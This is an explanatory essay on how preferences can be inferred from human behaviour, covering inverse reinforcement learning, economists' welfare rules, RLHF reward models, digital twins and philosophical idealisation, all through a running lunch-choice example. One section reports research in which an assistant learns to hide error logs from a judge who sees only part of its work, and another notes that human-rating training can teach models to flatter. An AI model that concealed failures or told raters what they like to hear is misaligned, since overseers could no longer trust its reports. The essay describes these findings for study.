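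This happens because of the canceling bonuses that made reward functions ambiguous in the salad bar example. Suppose the investigator thinks Maya's discount factor is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. The inferred reward function might include a bonus of 990 for reaching the salad bar and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 990 when she reaches the salad bar, so the two cancel and the investigator can't detect them. At 0.98, the penalty is discounted to 980, which leaves a surplus of 10 for going to the salad bar. That surplus could outweigh everything Maya cares about at lunch.

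This is a worst case, and nobody would expect an actual program to infer bonuses that large when small ones fit equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions considered might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Their measure is also severe because it doesn't account for how strongly the person feels. If someone picks cake 50.1% of the time and the investigator records 49.9%, the inferred ranking reverses the true one and the error counts as total, even though she hardly minds which lunch she gets. Getting β wrong, however, does no harm by their measure.

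*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of human bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank when the models improved.

The reassuring result has a deeper problem in Maya's case. The gap in the formula is the difference between her behaviour and what the model predicts given what she truly wants. In the spacecraft game, the researchers could calculate the gap because they knew where the players were trying to land, but an investigator doesn't know what Maya wants. Suppose the investigator assumes that the tray adds 2.2 to her log-odds of cake, when in truth she wants cake by 1.4 and her own plans hold her back in the morning. Given her true wants, the investigator's model would predict that she chooses cake 97% of the time at the tray and 80% in the morning,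 when the real figures are 80% and about 30%. The model is badly wrong, but it fits her choices perfectly if the investigator concludes that she wants salad.

### Testing people instead of watching them

In 2026, researchers turned to what an observer can learn by intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a person who learns from experience but misperceives it, and an observer who sees only her choices. Suppose Maya enjoys 60% of cakes and 70% of salads, and remembers every good lunch correctly but half of the bad ones as good. She then remembers enjoying 80% of the cakes and 85% of the salads. Biechy and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people explore, her choices would follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone with a perfect memory who really did enjoy 80% of the cakes and 85% of the salads. An observer who saw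 only their choices could do no better than guess which of them was biased.

The mix-up may not matter much for ordering lunch, because salad ranks first in both canteens and only the size of its lead changes. It would matter if the distortion differed between foods.

Confirmation bias does more damage than the mistakes of the learner studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which experience eventually corrected. If Maya dismisses disappointing cakes more firmly the surer she is that she likes cake, there is some chance that she will keep choosing it forever, even though salad would please her more. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal this bias, but they show how an experiment could. The observer arranges for the cake to be bad many times in a row. Someone without the bias gives up on cake, while someone with the bias who starts out sure enough that they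 like cake keeps choosing it. The observer can work out beforehand how many bad cakes are needed for a given level of initial confidence.

The test does not work for every bias. If Maya forgets some good lunches but always notices bad ones, a run of bad cakes affects her just as it would an unbiased person. The results so far come from proofs, simulations and trials on a language model. Even if the test succeeds, the investigator learns only whether Maya is too loyal to cake, not how much enjoyment she is willing to give up for less sugar. Christiano's lookup table already contains the outcome of every such experiment, so these experiments do not solve his problem.

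Another recent idea is to adjust β, the measure of how reliably a person picks the better option, for each response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that give less weight to every choice a person made in a situation likely to bias her, because they also discount the choices in which she avoided the bias. In Maya's case, an investigator would trust the 20% of tray lunches at which she took salad and discount the 80% at which she took cake. That is sensible if the tray tempts her, but the investigator must already believe it does to know which choices to discount.

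### Only what she never turns down

Economists who study welfare face the same problem when they have to decide whether a policy makes people better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that avoids guessing at hidden wants. They describe each choice by the options X and by an *ancillary condition* d, which is a feature such as the time of day that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect the evaluation. Option x is then unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

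x is better than y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) that contains both,

where C(X, d) is the set of options she might choose in that situation.

Rankings built this way are never circular. If salad beat cake, cake beat soup and soup beat salad, Maya could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each would lose to another. But she has to choose something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The rule therefore always leaves at least one option that nothing beats, even for a very inconsistent person.

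Maya sometimes takes salad with the tray in view and sometimes takes cake in the morning, so neither is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel let the economist exclude situations in which there is evidence that the person was not choosing properly. Excluding the choices she makes with the tray in view still doesn't settle the matter, because she orders cake on 30% of mornings. If the economist counts only her usual choice in each setting, salad is better when the tray is excluded and cake is better when the morning is excluded.

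Either choice could be excluded if Maya had misjudged her situation when she made it. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. They look left by mistake, not because they enjoy it, and an economist can show this without knowing anything about their deeper wants. Maya has made no such mistake, because she knows what is on the tray and what it will do to her. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel also argued that cues associated with a drug can disrupt the brain's forecasts of pleasure. If the sight of cake did something similar to Maya, there would be a case for excluding her choice from the tray, though someone would have to say how large the disruption must be before it disqualifies a choice.

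The rule is more useful when the economist can vary prices. Suppose a £3 discount on salad would make Maya take it in both settings, and a £2 discount on cake would make her take the cake in both. The rule then implies that cake is worth between £2 less and £3 more to her than salad. The economist can therefore reject a policy that replaces her cake with salad and charges her £2.50, because salad is worth at most £2 more to her than cake.

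### People whom the setting does not sway

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, looked for guidance from people who make the same choice under either of two frames. They assumed that this choice reveals what the person wants, and that a frame pushes people in only one direction.

Suppose 40% of Maya's colleagues take salad when the tray is in view and 75% take it when they order in the morning. If the tray never pushes anyone towards salad, the 40% who take salad with the tray in view would also order it in the morning, and the 25% who order cake in the morning would also take cake with the tray in view. So 65% of the colleagues choose consistently, and 62% of those (40/65) want salad. An economist can work this out without seeing the same person in both settings.

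The other 35% are harder to judge. The share of all colleagues who want salad could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone in this group wants cake, to 75%, if everyone in it wants salad. To narrow this range, the economist could compare the people who waver with consistent people who resemble them. If 80% of the consistent colleagues of Maya's age and with her worries about sugar choose salad, she probably wants salad too. But people with strong preferences are harder to sway, and may want different things from people with weak ones. Goldin and Reck suggested ways to adjust for this, though each needs further assumptions about how consistency and preference are related.

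The same arithmetic favours cake instead of salad if we apply it to Maya's days rather than to her colleagues. On 20% of days she would take salad even at the tray, and on 30% she would take cake even in the morning, so cake leads by three to two on the days when the setting makes no difference. The method does not specify whether to use her consistent days or the consistent choices of people like her.

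### Is there a rational person underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized an assumption behind much of this work. In their view, economists who correct people's choices for error treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent is supposed to have consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. They argued that psychology offers no evidence for such an agent and no explanation of how it would get its preferences.

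Their main example is very close to Maya's. Joe takes cake at a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and takes fruit when it isn't. They imagine a second person who feels everything that Joe feels but has full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Nothing in those advantages seems to guarantee that this person would ignore the position of the cake. If Joe simply feels more like cake when it is in front of him, he has made no error that better reasoning could correct.

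This is a strong objection to any model that gives Maya one fixed preference and treats the rest of her behaviour as distortion. It also applies to machine learning models that combine a fixed reward function with a biased planner, since they work in much the same way. The objection is consistent with the experiments on retirement plans, in which students corrected many of their inconsistencies but kept one kind even after seeing it.

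Daniel Hausman, who had earlier urged economists to abandon revealed preference, replied in *On the econ within* (2016) that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The reply works well for the American in the road because we can identify the mistake. We can say that the American would have looked right if they had remembered where they were, without supposing that all their preferences are consistent. But with Maya, we would first have to identify a mistake. The candidates so far are temptation in front of the tray and a failure of imagination after breakfast, and correcting one would lead to a different lunch than correcting the other.

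Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that their rule doesn't require hidden preferences. If Maya's choices leave cake and salad unranked, the rule leaves them unranked too. This avoids the objection, but the rule then provides no advice in cases like hers. Sugden accepted a similar limitation in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), where he argued that economists should give people opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of trying to satisfy their corrected preferences. On this view, the canteen should keep selling both lunches. That is attractive advice for a canteen, but it doesn't help a colleague who has to order for Maya while she is in a meeting.

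### Building a utility function from pieces

Armstrong accepted that an investigator has to add assumptions and tried to choose a workable set. His *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) describes how to synthesise a person's preferences into a utility function. It starts with comparisons the person makes mentally, which he calls *partial preferences*. When Maya pictures two afternoons that differ only in whether she feels sluggish, and one seems better to her, she has a partial preference. His basic normative assumption is that comparisons like this count as wants.

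Many partial preferences would never show up in behaviour. To find them, the investigator could ask hypothetical questions brief enough that asking them does little to change the person's mind. Maya also has *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish that the sight of cake influenced her less. The procedure gives every partial preference a weight, lets the meta-preferences adjust the weights, and adds up the results to get a single utility function.

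This procedure answers some of the earlier objections. The consistency comes from the procedure, so it doesn't need an inner rational agent, and Maya may remain as conflicted as ever. It also gives her a say in which of her desires count as temptations. Armstrong wanted an adequate result that would avoid disasters. He did not claim that the procedure would discover a utility function that already existed, and he granted that the procedure has many degrees of freedom.

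A simplified version of Maya's case shows how much depends on the assumptions about human error. Say her craving for cake has a strength of 6 and her wish for less sugar has a strength of 4. She wishes the craving had less hold on her, but she also dislikes being someone who worries about food.

| What the designer decides | Weight for cake | Weight for salad | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore her meta-preferences | 6 | 4 | Cake |
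| Let her wish about the craving halve it | 3 | 4 | Salad |
| Let that wish remove only a quarter of the craving | 4.5 | 4 | Cake |
| Also let her dislike of fretting halve the wish for less sugar, with the craving halved | 3 | 2 | Cake |
| Ignore her meta-preferences, but measure the craving in the morning, when it is only 3 | 3 | 4 | Salad |

The designer must also put a craving and a considered aim on a common scale, though Maya may never have compared them. Someone has to decide whether a passing thought counts as a partial preference, and how far a broad principle such as "be consistent" may override hundreds of smaller wants. Armstrong was wary of giving such principles too much weight, since a person may endorse one without noticing what she would have to give up.

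One defence is that none of this matters if every reasonable setting gives a tolerable result. That is surely true for lunch, because Maya would be fine with either option. The defence is weaker where the settings might lead to very different lives, such as in deciding whether she should take the job abroad or stay near her father.

The designer could ask Maya to choose the weights herself. Her answer would be another meta-preference, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give it. She might also answer differently in the morning than in front of the tray.

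## What models trained on human judgements learn

Armstrong's procedure would need someone to ask Maya a great many questions and decide how much each answer counts. Companies that build language models use a less laborious method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person judges better, and fit a *reward model*, a function that scores answers to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. The assumptions about human error are in the formula that turns judgements into scores, since nobody has to list the errors.

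### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, then

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how engineers fit it. They look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimising a penalty of −log P(winner beats loser), averaged over all the comparisons. If the model scores one answer a point above another, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge prefers that answer and 1.31 if the judge prefers the other, in which case the fitting pushes the two scores towards each other. The scores come from a neural network that reads the text, so the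 finished model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

Only differences between scores mean anything. A gap of 1.39 means that judges pick the higher-scoring answer four times in five, and adding 10 to every score doesn't change that rate. Because judges compare answers to the same question, we could also add a different number for each question. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the best answer to one question is worth more than the worst answer to another. Rawat adds that the comparisons determine the differences only over the range of options that people compared.

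The gap also measures how often judges prefer an answer, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. If 99 judges in 100 prefer an answer for its slightly neater layout, the gap is 4.6. If 60 in 100 prefer an answer because it warns them about a dangerous mix of medicines, and the rest find the warning a little tedious, the gap is 0.4.

What a model learns from human judgements depends largely on what the judges were asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are usually asked something like how well an answer follows the instructions. The paper calls their replies *goodness-of-a-kind* judgements. For example, Maya can judge one cake recipe better than another without wanting cake. A reward model fitted to such judgements approximates the standard the judges applied, which may have nothing to do with what any of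 them wanted for themselves.

### Hidden context and the average win rate

The formula assumes that all the judgements are based on a single set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when the judgements also depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the judge but that the reward model never receives, such as who the judge is, their instructions or their mood.

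They proved that, given unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*. The reason is fairly simple if we ignore a small term that keeps the scores from growing without limit. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) = Σ (share of comparisons in which x beats y),

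where both sums run over the other options y. If the predicted wins fell short, raising r(x) would reduce the penalty. An option needs a higher score to have more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the average win rates.

Suppose Maya's ranking of three foods depends on which of two moods she is in. On 60% of the occasions when someone asks her, she ranks salad (A) first, soup (B) second and cake (C) last. On the other 40%, she ranks soup first, cake second and salad last. The table compares her choices with the best fit.

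| Pairing | How often she picks the first | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Salad or soup | 60% | 42% |
| Salad or cake | 60% | 78% |
| Soup or cake | 100% | 82% |

Salad beats both soup and cake 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. Soup loses to salad but always beats cake, so it averages 70%, and cake averages 20%. The fitted scores are about 1.5 for soup, 1.2 for salad and 0 for cake, so a helper who relied on them would order soup. More comparisons would not change this. But if nobody had asked Maya about cake, salad would have come first, because it beats soup.

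Soup could be the right lunch, depending on how much Maya values each option in each mood. Suppose that in the first mood salad is worth 10, soup 9 and cake 0, and that in the second soup is worth 10, cake 5 and salad 0. Soup is then worth 9.4 on average and salad only 6. But if soup is worth 1 in the first mood and 2 in the second, and cake is worth 0 and 1, soup's average is 1.4, while salad's is still 6. Maya would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons that depend on unrecorded context, such as mood.

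If hidden influences are random and affect each option independently and in the same way, the fitted scores still rank the options by average value. Day-to-day changes in Maya's appetite might roughly meet this condition. Her two moods don't, because the change that makes soup more attractive also makes salad less attractive.

The same arithmetic applies when the contexts are different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the few who need the money. The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, since ranking a favourite's close rival last can help the favourite win.

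One study tested whether hidden context matters in real data, using a public collection in which some judges had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. It tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model fitted to the harmlessness judgements and 25% for the model fitted to both.

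To address this, they gave each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that the judgements depend on information the model doesn't have. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher 13% of the time instead of 32%, and it was no worse at judging helpfulness. A model like this could show that Maya's opinion of salad varies a great deal, but not whether she was mistaken in one of her moods.

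### Judges who see only part of what happened

Hausman's objection to revealed preference was that choices depend on beliefs, and it applies to judgements too. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a judge who sees only part of what an AI system did. The judge makes the best guess she can about the rest, so the value she assigns to what she sees is

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

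where o is what she sees, s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is the probability she gives it and G(s) is its value to her. If she sees everything, and is noisily rational, unlimited comparisons reveal G up to a constant, and that is enough to work out the best behaviour. If she doesn't, the reward model learns how good the events look to her.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a judge reads. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to the judge, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. When she reads a log with no messages, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. She therefore values the log at −0.6, much higher than the −5 she gives a visible failure. The assistant learns to hide its failures, although hiding them makes them worse for her. She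 would rate the empty log below a visible failure only if she thought the chance of concealment was above five in six.

Lang and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond the example. They assumed that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and compared the behaviour that looks best to her with the behaviour that really is best. If neither is best by the other's standard, the behaviour that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it leads her to overrate the results more than the truly best behaviour would. In *overjustification*, it gets worse results in order to stop her underrating them. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on proof of last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

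Knowing exactly what a judge believes helps in working out what the judge wants, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a café sells two soups that look and taste the same, one with added sugar and one without, and Maya thinks she is equally likely to get either. If she values a bowl at 4 without knowing which soup it is, each soup may be worth 4 to her, or the one without sugar may be worth 8 and the other nothing. Her comparisons would be the same in both cases, so a helper who knew her beliefs perfectly couldn't tell which was true. In simulations of four small installation problems, a method that took account of the judge's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's comparisons didn't determine the answer.

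The simplest way to learn about the soups would be to tell Maya which is which. Christiano's investigator could look up how she would then choose and what mood she is in, but would still need to decide how to combine the rankings from her two moods.

### Simulating a whole person

Instead of scoring answers, a model can simulate how a particular person would answer. This is the closest anyone has come to building Christiano's lookup table. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games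 two weeks later.

The researchers gave a language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, but withheld the person's answers to the test questions. They then asked the model to answer those questions as that person. The table shows results from a revised version of the study, which used a model from 2026.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
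| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, after training on other participants' answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not a rate of agreement. If we divide the averages in the table the same way, the interview scores 87% and giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so the interview adds about 12 percentage points.

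People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark for a model's predictions, but a model can exceed it. Maya picks cake 80% of the time at the tray, so her choices at any two lunches there would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A rule that always predicted cake would be right 80% of the time, or 118% of her own consistency, but it would contain no information about why she eats cake or whether she wants to.

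The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. Across five games, with choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations with an interview and survey answers, 0.27 for those with only demographic facts, and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

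An investigator who trusts what people say over what they do should be wary of taking that gap as a sign that a simulation of Maya would leave out her lapses. In the games, the simulations tended to err towards the choice that earned the most money, which economists often treat as the rational one. But a person who shares their winnings with a stranger may not be making a mistake that a simulation could correct.

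### Weaker results from digital twins

Other researchers have built simulations, or *digital twins*, of people from questionnaires. They mainly use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four waves. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original twins had an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

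Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and comparing 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. They measured accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that also do.

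| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers made almost no difference to accuracy, because a guess near the average is already close for most people. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.2, which is very low for learning how Maya differs from her colleagues.

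Park and colleagues' revised study is more encouraging. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation, not based on any particular person, 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations given an interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The newer language model may explain some of the contrast with Peng and colleagues' results, and so may the difference in tests. Most of Park and colleagues' questions were about attitudes, while Peng and colleagues used new tasks that were often unlike anything in the twins' data.

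Other results from 2026 are mixed. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulations from a Dutch panel's answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The simulations came closer to the overall spread of opinion but remained limited for individuals, and did worst on subjective questions and rare answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict personality from people's writing, and found that those with a low average error often made predictions close to the population average. GPT-4, by now an old model, was the most convincing exception. This pattern is a problem for preference models because a person most needs a model of her own where her wants are unusual.

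### Predicting choices, biases included

In *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues (2024) aimed to predict human behaviour in general by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on data from psychology experiments. The data include 10 million choices by about 60,000 people across 160 experiments, according to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary on the project. The main result, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), is that the resulting model, Centaur, fitted human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, even on some tasks absent from its training data.

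*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how much Centaur's success reveals about the mind, arguing that regularities hidden in the dataset may explain part of that success. Even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, it would still lack the error model Christiano asked for, because it would predict a lapse and a considered choice in the same way.

Centaur may still help researchers write error models. Researchers later used it as a benchmark, refining a simple, readable model of one task until its predictions were nearly as good as Centaur's. This approach could produce a much better description of how seeing a tray changes people's choices, though someone would still have to decide whether the change is a mistake.

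### Learning the missing assumptions from text

Language models have trained on an enormous amount of writing, such as novels, advice columns and court judgments, that often discusses what someone really wanted and where they went wrong. They may already have learned the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed are needed to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as most people can. Earlier writers on alignment had worried that nobody would be able to specify what people value in a form a machine could use. Barnett thought a language model came close to being such a specification, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a judgement back. He did not claim that this solved the whole alignment problem.

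The argument is persuasive for clear cases. If we describe the traveller on the wrong platform to a good language model, it will answer that they wanted to catch the train, not that they wanted to stand on a platform, as the greedy pair (G, D) would imply, or that they were trying to miss the train. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the model relies on the assumption that what people write about wants and mistakes is mostly right, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Few of us would reject that assumption, and no engineer had to specify it.

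Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had voiced many of the earlier worries, replied that he had always expected a capable AI system to understand what people want. He thought the hard part was making a system act on that understanding. A con artist may know exactly what his victim wants and use the knowledge against her. This distinction matters a great deal for safety, but Yudkowsky grants most of what Barnett needs to argue that a model can approximate what a person wants. The con artist's understanding of what his victim wants might be an excellent approximation, if someone could get an honest account of it. The same condition applies to language models, because training on human ratings can teach a system to give answers that people like to hear.

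Less familiar cases are harder for models. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models learn to reason reliably about what people ought to want by imitating human judgements, and cited studies in which strong models failed on subtle moral questions. Models have improved much since then, so those results may be out of date. Their other concern still applies. Without a theory of good reasoning about values, researchers can check a model's conclusions only against human judgements, which are often wrong.

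People also disagree about the cases that matter most here, as they did about Evans and colleagues' walker, who stopped at both the donut shop and the café. A language model that had learned human judgements perfectly could report this disagreement or give the majority's answer, but neither would show what the walker wanted.

### Whose judgements a model learns

If the assumptions come from human judgements, it matters which humans made them. The people who wrote the training text are one group, and the people a company pays to compare answers are another. Rawat argues that a reward model fitted to the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences, and that nobody should mistake the result for society's preferences.

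Some developers now replace many of the human judges with a language model. They may have the model compare answers using a list of principles they wrote, or just ask it which answer is better. Rawat points out that the resulting preferences no longer trace back to any sample of people. They depend on the developer's principles and on the data that trained the judging model.

If a model has little information about Maya, it will probably evaluate her cake as it would anyone's, just as the simulations given only demographic facts resembled a generic person more than the real one. If its training text came mostly from a culture that treats dessert as a temptation, it may classify the cake as a lapse. Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently suggests that training on text from another culture could have led to a different judgement. Detailed information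 about Maya would make the model's judgement less generic, but it would do less to reduce the influence of culture, because the model would still interpret that information by standards learned from other people.

### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have been trying to approximate the wrong thing. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, such as health, pleasure or loyalty to a parent, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. A reward function records the trade a person made on one occasion but not the reasons for it, so its scores may be a poor guide to what the person wants when circumstances change.

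Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore behave as a good assistant would. It should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, and it should not assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it should help the person understand it and leave the decision to them. It may put the person's values ahead of a momentary request, and it should refuse to help them harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training on human feedback already works somewhat like this, even if engineers describe it differently, because the people who rate the answers use standards such as helpfulness and honesty.

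Their view fits the two jobs Maya can't rank. A good assistant could find out what care her father would need and what the job abroad would involve, and then leave the choice to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be adequate for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality. They also accept that an assistant must still learn the preferences of each person it helps. A standard that tells the assistant to respect Maya's values helps less with choosing her lunch, because it doesn't specify whether her wish for less sugar is one of those values or a worry she would be glad to lose.

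The proposal also shifts some of the disagreement to what a good assistant does, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate. That may be easier than agreeing on what Maya wants, since people with very different tastes can agree that an assistant shouldn't manipulate anyone. But they would probably still argue about when an assistant may put a person's values ahead of her request, which is the question when Maya reaches for the cake.

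## Accounts of idealised preference

An assistant that puts Maya's values ahead of her request needs a way to find out what those values are. Philosophers who study what is good for a person have long used idealisation procedures to answer a similar question. In each procedure, they keep something about the actual person, such as her present desires, change something else, such as her knowledge, and conclude how someone should live or choose.

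### Adding information

Few philosophers define what is good for a person by her actual desires alone. A post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author shows why with the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. If whatever she desires were good for her, the bleach would be too. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out the usual revision, which is that something is good for a person if and only if she would desire it given full information about it and its consequences.

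Information can create desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it but doesn't want to try it.

In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this repair in which a person's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. This foresight would not make him less impatient. As in the hyperbolic discounting example, Maya could foresee perfectly that cake would leave her sluggish an hour later and still choose it at the tray, because at that moment she counts the bad hour at only half its value.

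John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the test to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is the plan she would choose with "deliberative rationality", after considering all the relevant facts and reflecting carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls also thought it irrational to care less about a time merely because it is further off. If Maya met that condition, she would count the bad hour in full and choose a plan with little cake, unless cake contributed to the plan in some other way, such as through lunches with friends.

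The economist John Harsanyi wanted a utilitarian theory to count people's preferences without counting their mistakes. In 1982 he defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition could exclude Maya's choices at the tray, if the sight of cake clouds her thinking, or equally her choices after breakfast, if being full stops her from imagining how hungry she will be. Someone has to decide which state of mind qualifies, as Bernheim and Rangel's economist had to decide which situations to exclude.

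Richard Brandt tried to do without such judgements in 1979. His procedure, *cognitive psychotherapy*, repeatedly and vividly confronts a person's desires with the facts to see which survive. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's description of it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Desires that survive are rational, and the rational action is what someone with those desires and full information would do. Brandt proposed replacing talk of "the best thing to do" with talk of "the rational thing to do", which he thought contained everything that was clear in the older phrase.

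A desire can pass Brandt's test without anyone approving of it. Suppose Maya's craving for cake began in childhood, when cake was a rare treat. Vivid reminders that she can now buy it any day might weaken the craving. If they didn't, the craving would be as rational by this test as her wish to eat less sugar, even if she hated having the craving.

### Wanting to want

A person can crave something and wish that she didn't. In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) built his account around this possibility. He began by defining values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition is only a schema until we specify what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

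Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains Lewis's view that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it without valuing it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person fully imagines the thing being valued. "We" refers to the people who share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may be talking only about himself.

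Imagining something is different from knowing facts about it. Maya may know all the statistics about sugar but never have imagined a month without a slump at two in the afternoon. Lewis's procedure would require her to imagine that month, and also the birthdays when she no longer wanted cake.

Lewis denied that his theory made other things values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that it came "too close for comfort" to implying this. The worry is serious for a theory of what is valuable in general, but much less serious for a model of Maya's preferences, which ought to change if Maya does.

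*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) is a debate about theories of this kind, in which Michael Smith discusses right action and Lewis discusses value in general. Smith argued that if someone judges an option desirable but despair or exhaustion leaves her with no motivation to choose it, she is to that extent irrational. He held that a perfectly rational person's motivation would not be affected in this way.

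Smith gave a fuller account of this person in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that what someone has reason to do is what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. That self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires more coherent and unified. This can give her new desires. If Maya wants to stay alert at work, be fit at sixty and have the energy to visit her father, she might form a general desire to look after her health, which would explain the others and could outweigh her desire for the cake.

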